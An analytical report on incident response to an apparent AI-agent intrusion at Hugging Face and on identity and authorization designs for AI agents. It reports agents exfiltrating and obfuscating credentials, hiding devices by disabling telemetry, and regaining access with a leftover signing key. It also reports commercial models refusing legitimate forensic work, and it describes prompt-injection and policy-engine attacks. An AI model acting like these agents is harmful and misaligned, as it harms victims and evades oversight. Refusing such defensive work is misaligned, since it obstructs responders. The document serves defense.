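The most useful signals, such as where a request comes from, do not depend on how fast the intruder works. A credential that a cloud provider issues to one server should normally be used only from that server, but at Hugging Face such credentials were used from two outside hosting companies. Kaspersky says rules to detect this are straightforward to write and produce few false alarms. The rules miss an intruder who sends requests from the compromised server, and they are harder to write for build servers whose addresses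 keep changing.

Unusual combinations of access can reveal an intruder even if each request looks normal. A worker that processes datasets has no obvious reason to request a storage component's tokens and then read stored secrets. Elastic has a rule that detects rapid reads of several secret objects, but on its own it could miss the most damaging read at Hugging Face, because all 136 keys were in one object. Elastic's separate rule for secrets read by a machine's or program's own account fits the case better.

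The agents ran Tailscale's software with reporting turned off. Tailscale points out that its network flow logs, which record connections between machines, come from both ends, so a machine that reports nothing still appears in the logs of the machines it contacts. A monitoring system can raise an alert when only one end reports a connection, but the customer must first turn on the logs and write rules that check them as they arrive. Otherwise, the logs help only with the later investigation. Kaspersky says a single key enrolled 181 devices at Hugging Face without triggering an alert.

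A decoy credential is a fake key or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. An attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intruder, and the more keys an intruder tries, the more likely it is to hit a decoy. For example, if an organisation mixes 14 decoys with 136 real keys and an intruder tries ten at random, it has about a 64% chance of hitting at least one decoy.

The agents did not choose at random, so decoys need to look like the most valuable keys, such as those that enroll devices or open clusters. Lee argues that agents cannot easily tell decoys from real keys, but he gives no test results. An intruder could also copy a decoy and never use it.

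### How services learn that access has ended

Continuous access evaluation shortens the last part of the response by having the identity provider notify services of important changes during a session, so they don't have to wait for a token to expire.

In Microsoft's version, services such as Exchange Online listen for events including a disabled account, a changed password and a finding that a user is at high risk. Suppose an administrator disables the HR officer's account. The identity provider notifies the email service, which rejects her next request even though her token is still valid. Her email program then has to request a new token from the identity provider, which refuses to issue one.

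According to Microsoft's documentation, an event can take up to 15 minutes to reach a service, although services can enforce rules about network location immediately. That is shorter than the hour or so that an ordinary token lasts, but a program sending one request a second can still make 900 requests in that time. Microsoft also allows tokens in these sessions to last up to 28 hours, because it relies on events to end them early. This makes an unnoticed theft worse, because no event is sent and the thief can keep using the token until it expires.

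The Shared Signals Framework does a similar job between companies. The OpenID Foundation approved the final version in September 2025, along with two profiles that define the events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile covers changes to sessions and devices, such as a revoked session or a laptop that no longer meets policy. The other covers account events, such as a disabled account or a compromised credential. The sender signs each event, so the receiver can check where it came from.

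These standards do not guarantee a quick response. A sender can deliver events immediately, but if the receiver collects them at intervals instead, an event may wait until the next collection. An event only reports a change, and the response depends on the receiver. Google, Apple and the identity provider Okta support parts of the framework, but every other application must add its own support before it can act on an event.

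Software identities benefit less than employees do. The events mostly describe users, their devices and their sessions. A database that accepts a fixed password does not receive events about that password, and neither do many systems that accept enrollment keys and stored API keys.

An access broker can act faster because the traffic passes through it. Delinea says StrongDM, a broker it promotes, aims to disconnect a session within five seconds of a policy change that forbids that session. This figure is a seller's description of the design, not a measured result, and it excludes the time taken to notice the problem and change the policy.

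### What an intruder keeps after one revocation

An intruder with several credentials loses access only when the last one stops working. If revoking credential i takes time Rᵢ, the time that matters is the longest:

R = max(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

Missing one credential can therefore undo the rest of the work. If responders have a 95% chance of finding each stolen credential, and the chances are independent, they have only a 36% chance of finding all 20 that an intruder took.

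The first automated scan of the captured traffic by Hugging Face's responders found only about a quarter of the secrets they later recovered, because the agents had split, scrambled and compressed the rest. If the company had replaced only the credentials found in that scan, the agents could have kept many that still worked.

Responders should first revoke credentials that can create other credentials, including signing keys, enrollment keys and rights to request tokens. Otherwise the intruder can replace access as fast as responders remove it. OpenAI's later agents regained administrator access on July 19 with a signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

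Cutting an intruder's network access can make many credentials useless at once, and Hugging Face ended the intrusion this way. Cutting access gives staff time to replace keys, but it doesn't affect keys for outside services that accept connections from anywhere. Other organisations may have to revoke those. The agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts at four other services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that on July 28, two weeks after the intrusion ended, OpenAI was still saying it would notify the services' owners.

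OpenAI could also shut down the intruder itself, which a victim usually can't do, but even that took several rounds. By July 23 the company believed it had shut down every workload that used the internal model's family, but it found another version running and stopped it on July 29.

### When commercial models refuse to help

Hugging Face had to decode thousands of the agents' commands to learn which credentials they had taken. It first sent this material to commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they "refused a large part of that work". The logs contained exploit code and stolen credentials, and the models' safety filters could not tell whether the requests came from someone investigating an attack or preparing one.

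The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. According to the timeline quoted by Schneier on Security, open-weight models deciphered most of the agents' encrypted material. Hugging Face says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

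Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety filters, which also obstruct criminals who use commercial models. A provider could exempt known security teams in advance. Lee thinks an exemption process can't replace a capable model that the organisation has already tested on its own equipment. His advice seems sound for any organisation that can afford the hardware, because a responder can't predict which requests a commercial model will refuse.

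### Revoking access automatically

If software can revoke access by itself, the response no longer waits for a person to decide, but a mistake can lock out an employee or stop a service. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, L the harm that immediate revocation would prevent, and C the cost of a false lockout. Automatic revocation is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or:

p > C / (C + L)

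If a false lockout does a twentieth as much harm as a real attack, an alert needs only about a 5% chance of being genuine to justify a lockout. An alert triggered by the use of a decoy credential should easily meet that threshold, but an alert that a program is working unusually fast may not.

Shared credentials raise C. Hugging Face's access broker used one credential across many clusters, which gave the intruder wide access and meant that revoking it automatically could have cut off every person and program that relied on the broker. Separate credentials give an intruder less access and let software revoke one without stopping the others.

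An attacker can also cause lockouts on purpose by using a stolen credential in an obviously suspicious way. Narrow, reversible actions limit the damage. Kaspersky suggests temporarily blocking the account or system that produces a burst of errors, or slowing its requests. Software could also disconnect one session or isolate one newly enrolled device while a person investigates. Lee's post-mortem recommends giving named people advance authority to shut down agents, so that nobody has to ask for permission during an incident.

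AI can also prepare a decision for a person to make. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an outage at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service, early on a Sunday morning. An agent investigated the alarm, ruled out other explanations and recommended a next step in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The on-call engineer only had to read its findings and choose. No adversary was trying to mislead the agent, however, and 14 minutes would still be too slow for the fastest intrusions, though it would have been quick enough on that Saturday at Hugging Face.

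### Language models as the policy engine

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets language models make and enforce access decisions. A coordinating agent receives each request and can consult eight specialised agents. Three of these check identity, certificates and known threats, and any of them can refuse the request. If they allow it, the other five assess factors such as the device's condition and recent activity. A formula combines the agents' scores, weighted by their confidence, and the system approves the request if the result passes a threshold. It then keeps checking the session and can revoke access without asking a person.

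On a test network, the system reached 95.0% accuracy, 93.9% precision and 96.3% recall. If every decision was either to allow or to refuse, these figures imply that the test had about equal numbers of requests that should be allowed and refused, and that the system got 3.7% of one group and 6.3% of the other wrong. At those rates, an organisation with 10,000 legitimate requests a day would wrongly refuse at least 370 of them.

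The wrong approvals are more worrying. If the errors are independent, an intruder who makes 50 different forbidden requests has an 85% chance of getting at least one approved, even at the lower error rate. A fixed rule that forbids a request blocks it every time.

Delay is another drawback. An approval can require nine agents, and the five supporting ones start only after the first three finish, whereas an ordinary policy engine can apply a written rule in milliseconds. The design therefore seems better suited to opening a session than to checking every request from a fast program.

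An attacker can also target the models. Roy and colleagues name hidden instructions, poisoned policy documents and a takeover of the coordinator as the main threats to such systems. They argue that a compromised agent can at worst deny service and can never approve access alone. That is convincing if the compromised agent is one of the three with a veto, because the other two can still refuse. It doesn't hold for the coordinator, which chooses the agents to consult and issues the final decision. A compromised supporting agent could also raise the combined score enough to pass the threshold.

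An attacker who tricks one of the three agents with a veto could lock out a real employee, which can be serious in itself, and the refusal can also lead the system to revoke her certificate. It would be safer to have fixed rules set the maximum access and let the models only restrict it further. A misled model could still lock people out, but it could not grant access that the rules forbid.

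## How could identity systems recognise AI agents and limit what they do?

Organisations also have to control the agents they let in on purpose. An employee's agent might need her calendar, her email and a company card, but the systems behind these are mostly built to recognise people, or programs that follow fixed instructions. Current proposals would give the agent its own identity, record whose authority it is using, and limit that authority to the task. Standards for other software already cover most of this, but few systems combine them, and an agent's identity doesn't show whether somebody has tricked it.

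### What a borrowed login hides

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use its owner's login. After the owner signs in, the agent works in the same browser session or with a copy of the owner's token, so every service identifies the agent as the owner. South calls this impersonation. It is hardest to detect when the agent controls a browser by reading the screen and clicking, because it then bypasses the APIs where a service would normally check a program's permissions.

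When an AI agent uses an employee's login, the logs don't show clearly which of them acted, and the policy engine can't treat them differently. If her job requires her to approve payments of €50,000, the agent can approve them too. Nobody can cut off the agent without also ending her session. The logs are also weaker evidence of what she wanted. If she clicks "cancel contract" herself, the log records her decision, but an agent may have inferred that decision from a long email thread or a voice message.

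Sharing an agent can also expose private data. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. OAuth lets a program act for one person at a time and has no standard way to limit the program to what everyone in the chat may see.

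### One trip, two agents

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a two-night trip to Lisbon for at most €900. Her agent will book the flights and hand the hotel booking to a travel company's agent.

Her agent first needs an identity of its own. Her employer registers the agent, and the platform it runs on gives it a workload identity with added details such as the model's name and version. South expects this to be the most common arrangement inside companies in the near term. The identity lets a policy distinguish the agent from the payroll program or block a model version with a known weakness. But the platform can verify the agent's identity only because it controls the machines the agent runs on. The travel company can't inspect those machines, so it has to trust the employer's statements through federation or ask for some other credential.

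The employee then signs in and approves the task. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether it has permission for the specific actions it requests. They think this can work much like the mechanism that lets a calendar app read someone's calendar, but with more carefully set limits because an agent chooses its own steps.

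An authorization server now issues a token that names both the employee and her agent. OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020, provides a way to do this. The table shows what the two agents' tokens might contain.

| | Her agent's token | The hotel agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority | The employee's | The employee's |
| Who is acting | Her agent | The hotel agent, called by her agent |
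| What it allows | Read her calendar for that week, and book flights and a hotel for up to €900 | Reserve one room in Lisbon for two nights, for up to €350 |
| Who accepts it | The calendar and booking services | The hotel reservation service |
| When it expires | After one hour | After ten minutes |

The policy enforcement point at each service can now log both names and apply a stricter rule to the agent than to the employee.

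The hotel agent's token is narrower than the token held by the agent that called it. If P₀ is everything the employee may do, P₁ is what she grants her agent, and P₂ is what her agent passes on, the rule at each hand-off is:

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

Identity systems can enforce this rule in two main ways. In the central approach, her agent sends its token to the authorization server and requests a narrower one for the hotel agent. The server can refuse, and it has a record of every hand-off, but each hand-off adds a delay and fails if the server is unreachable.

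The other approach lets an agent narrow a token without contacting anyone. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, do this with a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that only someone with the right secret can compute. The issuer starts the chain with a secret k, and each new restriction adds a step:

s₀ = MAC(k, token identifier)

sⱼ = MAC(sⱼ₋₁, restriction j)

Each agent passes on the list of restrictions and only the latest value of s. The hotel agent can add a restriction by computing the next value, but to remove one it would need an earlier value, which it can't work out from the latest. The issuer knows k, so it can recompute the chain and reject a token whose final value doesn't match.

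Neither approach makes an agent narrow its token before sharing it. A careless or misled agent could send its own €900 token to the hotel agent. Sender constraints would prevent the hotel agent from using that copy.

### Cancelling the whole chain

If the employee cancels the trip halfway through, her employer can revoke her agent's token, but the hotel agent may still hold a valid one. An authorization server that issued both tokens can look up the second and cancel it too. If agents narrow the tokens themselves, there may be no complete list of the copies. South describes revocation in such chains as largely unsolved. Companies can use the Shared Signals Framework to notify each other of a revocation, and an emerging protocol called OpenID Provider Commands would let an identity provider instruct a service to end a session. Both help only if the receiving company supports them.

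South therefore suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token. If the token allows m operations, the earlier limit on a thief's actions becomes:

N ≤ min(m, r × min(L, R))

With m set to 20, a thief can take at most 20 actions with a stolen token, no matter how fast they send requests. This limit suits machine-speed actors because it holds even if the token is revoked late. However, the services that accept the token must share one count. If five services each keep their own, the thief can take up to 100 actions.

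Revoking a token leaves the agent's registration in place, so the agent may be able to get a new one. Every connected system must delete the agent's identity and permissions to remove it permanently. One IETF draft would do this by extending SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and delete staff accounts automatically.

Even perfect revocation can't undo what an agent has already done. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted, and that nobody can recall information once it has reached the recipient. The employee would still have to cancel a confirmed room, and a hotel that had received her passport number would still have it.

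### Which parts exist

The table separates published standards from proposals, using South's paper for the position in October 2025 and later sources where they exist.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| A token naming both user and agent | Published IETF standard, 2020 |
| Sender-constrained tokens | Published IETF standards, 2020 and 2023 |
| Authorization in the Model Context Protocol | Published specification, revised July 2026 |
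| OAuth 2.1, on which that specification builds | IETF draft, 2026 |
| User consent for a named AI agent | IETF draft, October 2025 |
| Carrying identity and permission between organisations | IETF draft, October 2025 |
| Creating and deleting agents' accounts through SCIM | IETF draft, October 2025 |
| Signed web requests from agents | IETF proposal, October 2025 |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely adopted way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Its first version had no authentication. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, analysed the revision of July 28, 2026 and found that it supports short-lived tokens and ties each token to one server, so a malicious server can't reuse the token elsewhere. But the revision does not require an agent to narrow the rights it passes on, and it can't trace a request through a chain of agents back to the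 person who started it.

Their assessment of other features is less clear. One table lists MCP as partially supporting key replacement and revocation, but another lists both as absent. The tables are also inconsistent on audit records. They describe the tables as their own reading of the specifications and invite readers to check it.

MCP also governs only the connection between the agent and the tool's server. When South wrote, no full standard covered how that server should sign in to the database or code repository behind it. A2A, a separate protocol for agents that call one another, described how they should authenticate but did not specify how one agent should limit what the next one does.

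Registration can be weak too. MCP has relied on a method that lets any client register itself and receive credentials, with no link to an accountable person or company. These credentials, like the enrollment key at Hugging Face, show only that somebody completed the registration step. Under one proposed replacement, the client publishes a description of itself at a web address, which at least links the client to whoever controls the site.

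Deployment lags behind the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by H. Zhou and colleagues that examined 7,973 live MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 of the OAuth-protected servers they tested had at least one flaw in how they authenticated users. Some of the open servers may offer only harmless public information, but the flaws in the protected ones suggest that publishing a better standard will not be enough.

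Companies already sell identity systems for agents. South names products from Microsoft and Okta but says that different vendors' systems work together only to a limited extent. A service run by one company may therefore not recognise an agent identity bought by another. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that in September 2026 Nvidia added a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

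### What NIST has done since February

NIST is still working out what to recommend. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They also raised the problem that an agent may have permission to read several sources separately, then combine them into a summary that its user has no right to see.

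They proposed to build on MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, workload identity, SCIM and a NIST-backed method for writing detailed access rules. They limited the project to agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security tools and programs that write and release software. They left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first results will include little about intruders.

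The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November 10 talk. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST staff have also begun a series of articles. Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future* in August, and Booth (2026) followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which the concept paper had listed as relevant.

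NIST intends to produce a practical guide with example systems built in its laboratory, but it has not yet done so. Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as planned.

### How the designs perform in tests

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker completely controls what the AI model writes. A good system should still keep the agent within the authority it was given. They consider four threats: an agent tricked into misusing its authority, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised second agent.

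They first built a typical agent system, in which one powerful bearer token passes unchanged from agent to agent and the model decides what it may do. All four attacks worked against it. They then examined three popular toolkits for building agents and found that none limited an agent's authority by default. They ran the attacks on LangGraph with a script in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two, CrewAI and AutoGen.

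Their solution is a broker of about 160 lines of code that stands between the agents and their tools. It issues a new token each time one agent hands work to another, limits the token to the subtask, ties it to the receiving agent's workload identity, and checks every tool call without using the model. The broker blocked all four attacks and 11 more aimed at its own design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios on a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised second agent could take all 8,100 with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

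The speed is the most useful result because it shows that software can check every action without noticeably slowing an agent down. The other results are less surprising, because random forgeries should fail against any sound signature scheme and the average of 1.5 actions reflects the size of the tasks the researchers delegated. That average doesn't show that an organisation could predict a real agent's needs so precisely. The broker can stop a misled agent only when the agent's token doesn't permit the harmful action.

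Dantuluri and Sundi did not test the broker with a live AI model or connect it to any of the toolkits, and they have not released the code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. They report one successful attack on the broker, in which a thief uses a stolen token and also presents the victim's workload identity.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a token may allow a broad class of actions, while a service may want proof that one particular request meets the policy. In the paper's design, the agent produces a zero-knowledge proof that links its identity, the request, the circumstances and the policy, without revealing private details such as the employee's spending limit. A thief can't transfer the proof to another agent or request.

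They built a prototype of part of this. Over 20 runs, preparing and generating a proof took about 414 milliseconds on average, and checking it took 309. These times include starting the software, so a service that stays running should be faster. At this rate, an agent that needed a new proof for each of 300 actions in sequence would spend more than three and a half minutes generating and checking proofs. Proving a whole plan once would be quicker, but the service would then have to make sure the agent follows the plan.

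The prototype can't ensure that. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasise that a valid proof shows that a request was permissible, not that the agent then carried out that same request. They suggest adding evidence from trusted hardware. They have not yet implemented the link to the circumstances of the request or tested a chain of agents, so the design does not yet cover the Lisbon trip.

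Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, deal with an agent that goes wrong after it has delegated a task. (Their model is unrelated to the similarly named Agentic-ZTA, which uses language models as the policy engine.) Suppose an attacker takes over the employee's agent after it has called the hotel agent. The hotel agent's token is still valid, and an ordinary check would accept it. In Agent-ZTA, the permissions it can use at any moment are:

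usable permissions = delegated permissions ∩ permissions allowed in the chain's current state

The policy engine could then let the hotel agent search for rooms but not book one. If the hotel agent reads something malicious, the engine also re-evaluates what the employee's agent may do for this trip. Her agent's unrelated tasks continue as before. If a required security report is missing or too old, the engine refuses the request.

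This would be a sensible addition to revocation, but Khan and Syed have only written a specification with worked examples, and have not built it or measured its performance. It also depends on something else to detect the takeover, so a fast intruder could finish before any warning reached the policy engine.

### Limits that one token can't enforce

Even when every token in a chain is correct, the agents together can do more than the user allowed. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each of which is also allowed to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the user ends up with two items. Similarly, the employee's agent could give two hotel agents €350 each and pay for two rooms.

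The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the budget before spending it. The system has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or two fast agents could both claim the last €350. Banks and shops already use similar methods, but agents make them harder to apply. If a booking request times out, an ordinary program repeats it with the same reference number, so the hotel can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead try another hotel, even though the first booking may have gone through.

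Least privilege also depends on the plan an agent chooses. To find the employee's frequent-flyer number, her agent could ask her or search her entire mailbox. Access to the whole mailbox is necessary for the search but not for the task. Zhou and Zhang argue that the agent should therefore look first for an adequate plan that its existing permissions allow, and request more only if it can't find one.

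A tool may also start doing something new, such as a booking tool that begins sending customer details to an advertising company. If it keeps the same name and accepts the same instructions, the employee's old approval would appear to cover it. Zhou and Zhang propose listing every effect each tool can produce, so the system can compare the list with what the user approved. Keeping these lists accurate is an open problem, particularly for outside services whose code only the provider can inspect.

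### Would an intruder register as an agent?

One objection to all these designs is that an intruder will not identify itself as an AI agent. The agents at Hugging Face presented stolen tokens that belonged to people and programs, and would have had no reason to request a label identifying them as AI. If a service treats unlabelled requests the same as labelled ones, labels restrict only the agents that cooperate.

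Systems inside an organisation should refuse requests from anything without a recognised identity. A payroll database, for example, can accept requests only from registered programs, registered agents and staff who have signed in with a passkey. An intruder then has to take over one of these, and sender constraints make that harder than copying a token. Labelling agents makes this strict rule practical, though it doesn't stop intruders, because legitimate agents no longer need to borrow their users' logins.

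Public websites can't be so strict, since most of their visitors are anonymous people. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, would let an agent's operator sign its web requests so that a site could recognise well-behaved agents and give them more access. South reports support from companies including Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic. But an agent that controls an ordinary browser can leave out the signature and pass as a person. To exclude it, the site would have to demand a personhood credential from every visitor, and even then a person could lend theirs to an agent. South worries about a two-tier web in which anonymous software gets little access.

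Labels could still help when a company's own agent misbehaves. If OpenAI had signed all its agents' outgoing requests at a gateway they couldn't bypass, Services Australia could have seen from its own logs who was behind the Medicare breach. The company would have to add the signature, because an agent that is already breaking rules can't be relied on to do it.

### When a recognised agent is misled

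Another objection is that an agent with a genuine identity can still be misled. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a hotel's web page could contain hidden instructions to forward the guest's itinerary to an outside address. If an employee's agent followed them while booking a room, it would have the right identity and a valid token, so verifying its identity would not establish that the employee wanted the itinerary sent.

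The attack can also be delayed. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) describes instructions that stay in an agent's long-term memory until a later event triggers them. By then the agent may be working on a different task with greater permissions.

Training models to ignore such instructions helps, but Dantuluri and Sundi cite an argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that agents may always remain vulnerable. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore want the access decision made outside the model. Under per-action authorization, a policy engine checks each action and its details against what the user approved. It would block the agent from sending the itinerary to an address that isn't on the approved list, however convincing the hidden instructions were.

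This works only if the approved details reach the final check. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a credential that only grants permission to send mail, without the user's restriction, the mail service will correctly accept it and let the agent send the summary to Bob.

Researchers have also built systems that control which information can influence a decision. One of these, CaMeL, separates the part of the agent that plans from the part that reads untrusted text, and tracks where each piece of data came from. A hotel's page can then supply the price of a room but can't add a new recipient for the itinerary. Zhou and Zhang generalise this into a rule that a source can provide evidence for a choice the user has already allowed, but has no authority to expand what the user allowed.

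Token restrictions don't prevent all misuse. Booking a fake hotel in Lisbon for €340 would satisfy every restriction in the hotel agent's token. A narrower token would reduce the possible loss, but preventing the booking would require checking the hotel, either manually or against a trusted list.

### Human approval and its limits

The usual way to handle this remaining risk is to ask the user to approve the action. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, has the user sign a general instruction and then the specific purchase the agent proposes. The employee would see the hotel's name and might notice something was wrong. However, the protocol also lets an agent sign for her if the purchase meets conditions she set in advance, and a well-designed fake could meet them.

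Asking a person to approve every action does not work when an agent acts at machine speed. South imagines a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to whatever gets the most clicks. The agent could make hundreds of changes within seconds. Approving 300 changes at ten seconds each would take the analyst 50 minutes, and she would probably start approving them without reading them. The EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk AI, but careless approvals would not provide it.

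South recommends approving limits instead of individual actions. The analyst could set a maximum budget, a list of campaigns and a limit on the number of changes per minute. The system would enforce these limits and ask for her approval only when the agent requested something unusual or risky. An existing standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication sends the request to her phone with a description of the action, and the agent can continue with other work while it waits.

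This reduces the number of prompts, but somebody still has to write good limits. South suggests that users state what they want in ordinary language and AI translate it into fixed rules. The translation can go wrong, so Zhou and Zhang want the system to show users the resulting limits and keep the version they approve. They also suggest grouping related actions into one request, reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and telling the user whether a less intrusive option exists. They consider doing all this without weakening the limits an open problem.

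The system must also carry out the action the user saw. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP, in which the user approves an exact description of an operation and a separate program, which holds the credentials, performs only that operation. A misled agent can still propose something harmful, but it can't show the user one action and perform another. An approval should also expire, because prices and circumstances may change while a request waits on the user's phone.

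### Extend OAuth or build something new?

Researchers and companies disagree about whether agents need a new identity system. South and Booth and colleagues want to build on OAuth and workload identity. Organisations already run these systems, security specialists know their weaknesses, and an agent that requests data from a service is in many ways an ordinary client. Dantuluri and Sundi similarly find that the necessary parts are mature, but that nobody has combined them into a standard for agents that call other agents.

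Huang and colleagues argue that OAuth, OpenID Connect and SAML were made for people and large, fixed applications, and that their broad permissions can't handle short-lived agents with complicated chains of delegation. They would give each agent a decentralized identifier, which it could prove was its own with a private key, without relying on a central identity provider. Other organisations would issue verifiable credentials, signed statements about what the agent is and may do. A new directory, the Agent Name Service, would help agents find one another.

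Some companies have a commercial interest in this approach. SpruceID, which builds software for verifiable credentials and digital wallets, told NIST in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that its experience could be adapted to agents. Established identity companies have an interest in extending OAuth instead, because that keeps customers on systems they already sell.

The criticism of OAuth is partly out of date. Token Exchange can already record a chain of delegation, and organisations can make permissions as narrow as they want. The criticism is stronger when agents work across organisations. South accepts that existing methods work well for an employee's agent using her company's own tools, but fall short when the agent deals with other companies, works for long periods without her, or acts for several people at once.

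Even with a new layer, the travel company would still have to decide whose credentials to believe, just as it now decides which identity providers to accept. A decentralized identifier shows that an agent controls a key, but a criminal can create as many keys as they like. The company would also need a way to learn that a credential was no longer valid.

South suggests combining the two approaches. An agent could present a verifiable credential where organisations share no identity provider, and use ordinary OAuth tokens elsewhere. This seems the most practical option, because a company can start limiting its own agents now without waiting for wider agreement on a new system. For the Lisbon trip, the employer could manage its side with existing standards, and only the hand-off to the travel company would need something new.
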